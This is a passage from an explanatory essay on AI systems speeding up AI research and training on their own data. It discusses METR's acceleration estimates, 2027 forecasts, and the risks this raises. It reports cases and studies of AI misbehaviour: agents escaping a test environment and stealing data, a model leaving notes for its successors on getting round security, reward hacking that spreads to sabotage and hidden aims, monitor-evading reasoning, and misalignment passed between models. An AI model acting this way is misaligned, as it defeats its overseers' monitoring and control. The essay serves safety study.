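The comparison is a hard one because SDPO is a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most human researchers given the same task and budget would probably fail to match it too. The test also covers only one invention, and models have improved since. The test shows that these models could not reliably do this kind of research alone, but a model can speed up research a great deal without that ability.

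### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence about that kind of help comes from the evaluation organisation METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

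METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

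Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by the usual pace.

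METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.7), so it has sped up progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing used for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more computing for testing their ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing would make progress twice as fast, but doubling labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the added computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

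AI's help still mattered, since the extra computing was worth buying partly because AI had produced more ideas to test. But if every further speed-up needs a matching increase in computing, the loop can go no faster than the company can obtain chips.

### Whether the speed-up will continue

A doubling of speed sounds like the accelerating case of the growth model, but it could happen with any value of r. In the model, capability grows at a monthly rate of

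r × (this month's effort) / (total effort so far)

If AI takes over the coding in a laboratory and doubles its research effort, the rate of improvement doubles at once, even if r is only 0.5. Without further increases in effort, the rate then declines as cumulative effort grows. A single rise in speed therefore shows that AI has added a lot of effort, but not that the next round will be faster again.

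Tom Davidson draws a similar distinction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in capability recently brought a large rise in the amount of research that AI can do. He now thinks this step is much stronger than he used to.
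- **From labour to total effort.** Progress roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of computing for experiments. This rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which he attributes to some economists, but a shortage could still appear later. He changed his mind only slightly here.
- **From effort back to capability.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. That suggests somewhat higher returns than he had assumed.

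The second of these conclusions depends on how much of the doubling came from labour. If Tadepalli is right about the growth in computing power for experiments, Anthropic avoided the bottleneck partly by buying more of that computing power, and the evidence against bottlenecks is weaker than Davidson suggests.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the details of METR's findings on bottlenecks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) finds that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

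Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's earlier warning threshold by mid-July. Both thresholds concern the current speed of progress, so crossing either one would not show that progress will keep getting faster.

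### How much comes from coding, and how much from data

The argument from self-made data needs more than a speed-up. It needs the data loop to be responsible for a good part of it.

Coding probably accounts for much of the gain so far. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this increase and estimated with each that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

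By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour while computing follows its earlier path would make progress about 1.46 times as fast, which is roughly two thirds of the extra speed that METR's estimates attribute to AI. Researchers would have to become about 2.6 times as productive to account for all of it, which Kwa's lower limit does not rule out. This calculation is rough, because lines of code are a poor measure of research and the figures come from different months. But it shows that AI's help with coding could have produced the whole effect, without a separate contribution from the data loop.

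Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the acceleration comes from self-generated data. METR had access to figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing used for each, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. But Bot Mutiny notes that the public version doesn't divide the acceleration among stages of training. Davidson comes closest to an estimate when he says that reinforcement learning made progress easier, but he gives no number.

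The effects may not separate cleanly, because models owe part of their coding skill to self-generated data. A company could measure the more direct effect by training two copies of the same starting model with the same code and computing power, one on solutions produced by last year's model and the other on solutions from this year's. The difference in the copies' performance would show how much the data had improved, and repeating the test each year would show whether the gains were growing.

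Bot Mutiny also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This fits Epoch AI's results.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings persuaded the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to bring its forecasts forward. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

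In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in November that such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their calculation, like the one above, puts the AI-driven pace at 1.7 times the historical rate, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

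They arrived at their dates for a superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | No | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | No | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 estimate | Yes | February 2027 |

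The first three methods don't depend on the fifth premise. They assume that recent trends continue, without additional acceleration from automation, and still forecast a superhuman researcher by the middle of 2028. Someone who doubts that improvement compounds can therefore accept those dates and disagree only about what happens afterwards.

The full model includes the feedback, but the date it forecasts is less certain than it looks. The forecast moved later when the group also required the model to match an estimate that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues take this as a sign that their model was wrong and list possible reasons, without reaching a firm conclusion. It could also mean that METR's estimate is too high, since METR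 would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3.

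## What this would change about catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of outcomes such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. How much the data loop adds to that risk depends on how wide a range of tasks it works on.

In the *narrow case*, training on self-generated data works only where a program can check the answers. AI systems become far better than people at mathematics, programming and similar tasks, but people still choose the research questions and set the pace. This case still carries risk, because a program can also check whether an attempt to break into a computer succeeded. The main dangers are misuse of these very capable systems and accidents with them.

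In the *broad case*, all five premises hold. AI systems also learn from the loop the judgement that research requires, and each round of improvement makes the next one faster. The dangers of the narrow case remain, and AI systems also do most of the building and checking of their successors, while people have less and less time to notice a mistake.

### Computing power in place of human text

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the public stock of human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032. A loop that makes its own training examples removes this limit for every skill it can practise. It needs more chips, though, because search takes far more computation than the training that follows.

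Governments would therefore lose influence through copyright rules, which can slow a developer that needs new human text but hardly affect one that doesn't. They would keep their influence over computing power, which is easier to watch because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its preamble counts computation used to generate synthetic data towards that total.

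Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ operations to find and check solutions, then 10²³ to train a small model on the best ones. A rule that counted only the final training would put this model at a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, although the whole process used ten times the threshold.

Even a well-written rule may be hard to enforce. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips in constant communication, but copies of a finished model can write solutions in many separate places. An inspector who finds chips running a model can't easily tell whether its answers go to customers or into a training set. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. In the narrow case, this probably happens slowly enough for governments to adjust their thresholds. In the broad case, AI systems find the better algorithms themselves, and a fixed threshold could soon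 miss dangerous models. But if experiments need as much computing as some researchers think, the supply of chips would also limit progress in the broad case, and controlling it would matter more than anything else a government could do.

### Progress before release

If Gwern is right that an AI company gains more by training on its strongest model's output than by selling access to the model, outsiders will learn late what AI can do. If the improvement is narrow, they might see a sudden jump in programming skill when the company releases a model, and companies that defend computer networks would have had no time to prepare.

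In the broad case, the same release delay hides a larger lead as progress accelerates. In the growth model with an r of 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, a company that releases every model 12 months after building it is one doubling ahead of the public at the end of the first doubling and more than two ahead at the end of the fourth.

Outsiders already learn of some AI incidents late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and stolen data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that nobody discovered this for several days. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers only recently found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May.

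But secrecy has limits. Companies need revenue, and a rival may release a similar model first. Outsiders can also study a company's research from within, as METR did for eleven weeks at Anthropic, although Anthropic decided which findings METR could publish. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff begin to use them.

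Such measures suit the narrow case fairly well, because a report every three months is useful if the strongest model changes once or twice a year. In the broad case, the report could describe a system the company has already replaced. Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Coordination makes more sense if a company that slows down alone would fall behind quickly.

### Reasoning that people did not write

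Developers often watch an AI agent with a *monitor*, usually another language model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block a harmful step. A model that learned to reason from human examples tends to write readably. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to preserve this, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions became hard to read.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has tracked how easy these models are to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This matters because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

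The AISI findings don't show how much of this comes from self-made data. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) comes closer by measuring how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what the reasoning looks like. Better pretraining improved the first ability, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. A model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may leave a monitor nothing to read, and one that controls its written reasoning could omit what the monitor looks for. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

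Other results suggest the opposite. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning on request, and that they got worse at it with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes easier monitoring as a by-product of reinforcement learning with a verifier. Developers can also train models directly to be easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The method made three models easier to monitor after other training had made their reasoning less informative.

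In the narrow case, readable reasoning is less important, because Lean can verify a proof regardless of how AlphaProof found it. An agent can still do damage on the way to a correct answer, so overseers still need to watch its actions. In the broad case, no program can check a research plan, so overseers would have to rely heavily on the reasoning behind it.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

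A verifier checks whether an answer is right, but a model can learn other things from a right answer. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except numbers in the right format. A "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, trained on these lists without seeing the instruction. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent.

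Students also picked up worse traits. After training on insecure code, another teacher had become broadly *misaligned*, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. A student trained on its filtered numbers gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. The mathematics suggests why. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the outputs the student copies. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by η · JᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

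d · (η JᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

Training on the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights further from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This holds only if both models start from the same weights, as successive models in a data loop often do.

The formula doesn't give the size of the effect, which may be small in full-scale training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in small open models. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. Preferences transferred most strongly when the addition was medium-sized, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. The transfer also depended on context. In one experiment, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent when the test used the same standing instruction as the training,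 but was only 12.9 percent without that instruction. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's models in the same way because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A model could also influence its successors openly. Schlak cites Reuters' sources as saying that an AI system inside OpenAI left notes on how future versions could get around security measures. If such notes ended up in training data, the next model could learn from their plain text, without a signal hidden in numbers.

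Developers can limit inherited faults in the narrow case by starting again from an older model and keeping only the checked solutions. In the broad case, AI systems choose and filter much of the data, so a fault in one system could affect which examples the next is trained on.

### How learning to cheat spread to other behaviour

The loop can also create new faults. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick makes a program exit before the tests run, so it appears to pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated.

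When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims behind acceptable ones. While working on code meant to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With this prompting, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to act like someone who breaks rules.

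Later tests give mixed evidence on how general these results are. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and instructions that described possible cheats. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but inoculation prompting kept their misalignment close to that of models that had not learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI found no measurable benefit from inoculation in other open models, but acknowledge that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make this hard to interpret. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat became more deceptive during training about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

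Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged, but reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Combined misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. A developer who questioned the model between rounds of training would have been falsely reassured about the next round.

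A remedy for misalignment can also hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but to 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for answers in a code template. Inoculation prompting also left similar triggers, but fewer when a model trained on its own outputs, as it does in a data loop. However, Anthropic's alignment blog reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) used inoculation prompting to stop models from inheriting traits subliminally.

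Researchers deliberately made cheating easy in these experiments, so the results don't show how often it would spread in a company's normal training. In the narrow case, developers can reduce the danger by using sounder verifiers such as Lean, which leaves far less room for cheating than a test suite. The broad case requires learned judges for many tasks, and models can exploit those judges. A model that has learned to cheat would then help produce and select its successor's training data.

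### Iterated amplification

The same loop might also make AI safer. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, saw the program as a working example of the structure he wanted for aligned AI. This was iterated distillation and amplification, the scheme that *AI 2027* borrows. In Christiano's version, a person with help from copies of a model takes the place of tree search:

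1. The person receives a hard question and divides it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. A new model trains to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process on harder questions with copies of the new model.

A city official deciding whether to build a flood barrier could have copies of the model estimate its cost, the likely damage without it and the price of moving people elsewhere, and then weigh the answers. If every question divides into five and each model learns perfectly, the fourth model reproduces the work of a group that answers 5⁴ = 625 questions at its lowest level. No single person could supervise that much work, but human judgement would guide how the parts fit together. The original scheme, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano,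 Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones and needs no outside score that a model could exploit.

The hope that later models will stay aligned rests on induction. The first model is weak and does what the person wants. If a person working with aligned copies of a model gives aligned answers, and training on those answers produces an aligned model, every later model is aligned too. Christiano recognises that whether alignment is preserved depends on the kind of search. Using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve it, but having a person think for longer with trustworthy help might.

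Both steps have to work in every round. Suppose each round has a 1 percent chance of introducing a lasting fault that nobody notices. The chance of having no such fault is then about 95 percent after five rounds, but only about 61 percent after fifty. A per-round failure rate that could be acceptable for a short loop in the narrow case would be alarming for a long one.

Most doubts concern the training step. A model that reproduces the group's answers may have learned something other than the group's intentions, and the difference may appear only in unfamiliar situations. A commenter on Christiano's essay called making this step safe the approach's hardest challenge. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, adds that Go blurs the distinction between capability and alignment because people judge a Go program only by how well it plays, whereas an adviser can become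 more capable without wanting what its user wants. Yudkowsky objected more broadly, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, that he saw no concrete version in which all the parts worked at once, and he thought Christiano's answers to some difficulties made others worse. Christiano wrote in *Capability amplification* that this part of his programme seemed less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

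Tests have mostly examined whether dividing up problems works. In the 2018 paper, models learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, but a simple program took the person's place. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise sections of a book, then summarise the summaries. People who had read the book gave human summaries an average of about 6 out of 7, and gave the best model's summaries a 6 only 5 percent of the time. Sakana AI's more recent teams of model copies used a method related to amplification, but without the person, and ran for two cycles.

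None of these experiments tested whether alignment survives many rounds. The work on inherited traits and reward hacking tests the training step more directly. It gives reason for caution, because training can pass on or create traits that aren't visible in the training examples. Subliminal learning could in principle pass on good traits as easily as bad ones, so it doesn't show that the scheme must fail, but someone would have to confirm that the first model's traits were good.

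### Whether narrow systems are easier to bound

Another reason for hope applies only to narrow systems. AlphaProof only searches for proofs in Lean, so it needs no internet connection, bank account or knowledge of its users. It could become much better at proofs without becoming better at persuading or deceiving people. If most of the benefit of self-generated data comes from systems like this, society could get the proofs and efficient programs without giving a general agent control over anything important.

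This argument works well for AlphaProof but is weaker for most of the systems companies build. Those systems start as language models trained on a large part of what people have written. Companies then train them on checkable tasks and let them act on computers. A verifier limits which answers earn a reward during training, but it doesn't limit what the model can do afterwards. Training on mathematics can also improve other skills, as the experiments on conversation showed, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on a narrow set of tasks will be capable only of those tasks.

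A narrow system's output can also be dangerous. A program that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them or help an attacker shut down a hospital. The same test confirms a weakness in either case. Keeping the system off the internet prevents it from launching the attack itself, but someone still has to decide who receives its findings.

For now, the difficulty of checking work may delay the broad case. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that verification is the main obstacle to autonomous self-improvement, and that a loop may halt after one round if the AI can't tell whether its output is any good. If developers overcome that obstacle with learned judges, they also lose the checks that make a system like AlphaProof easy to bound.
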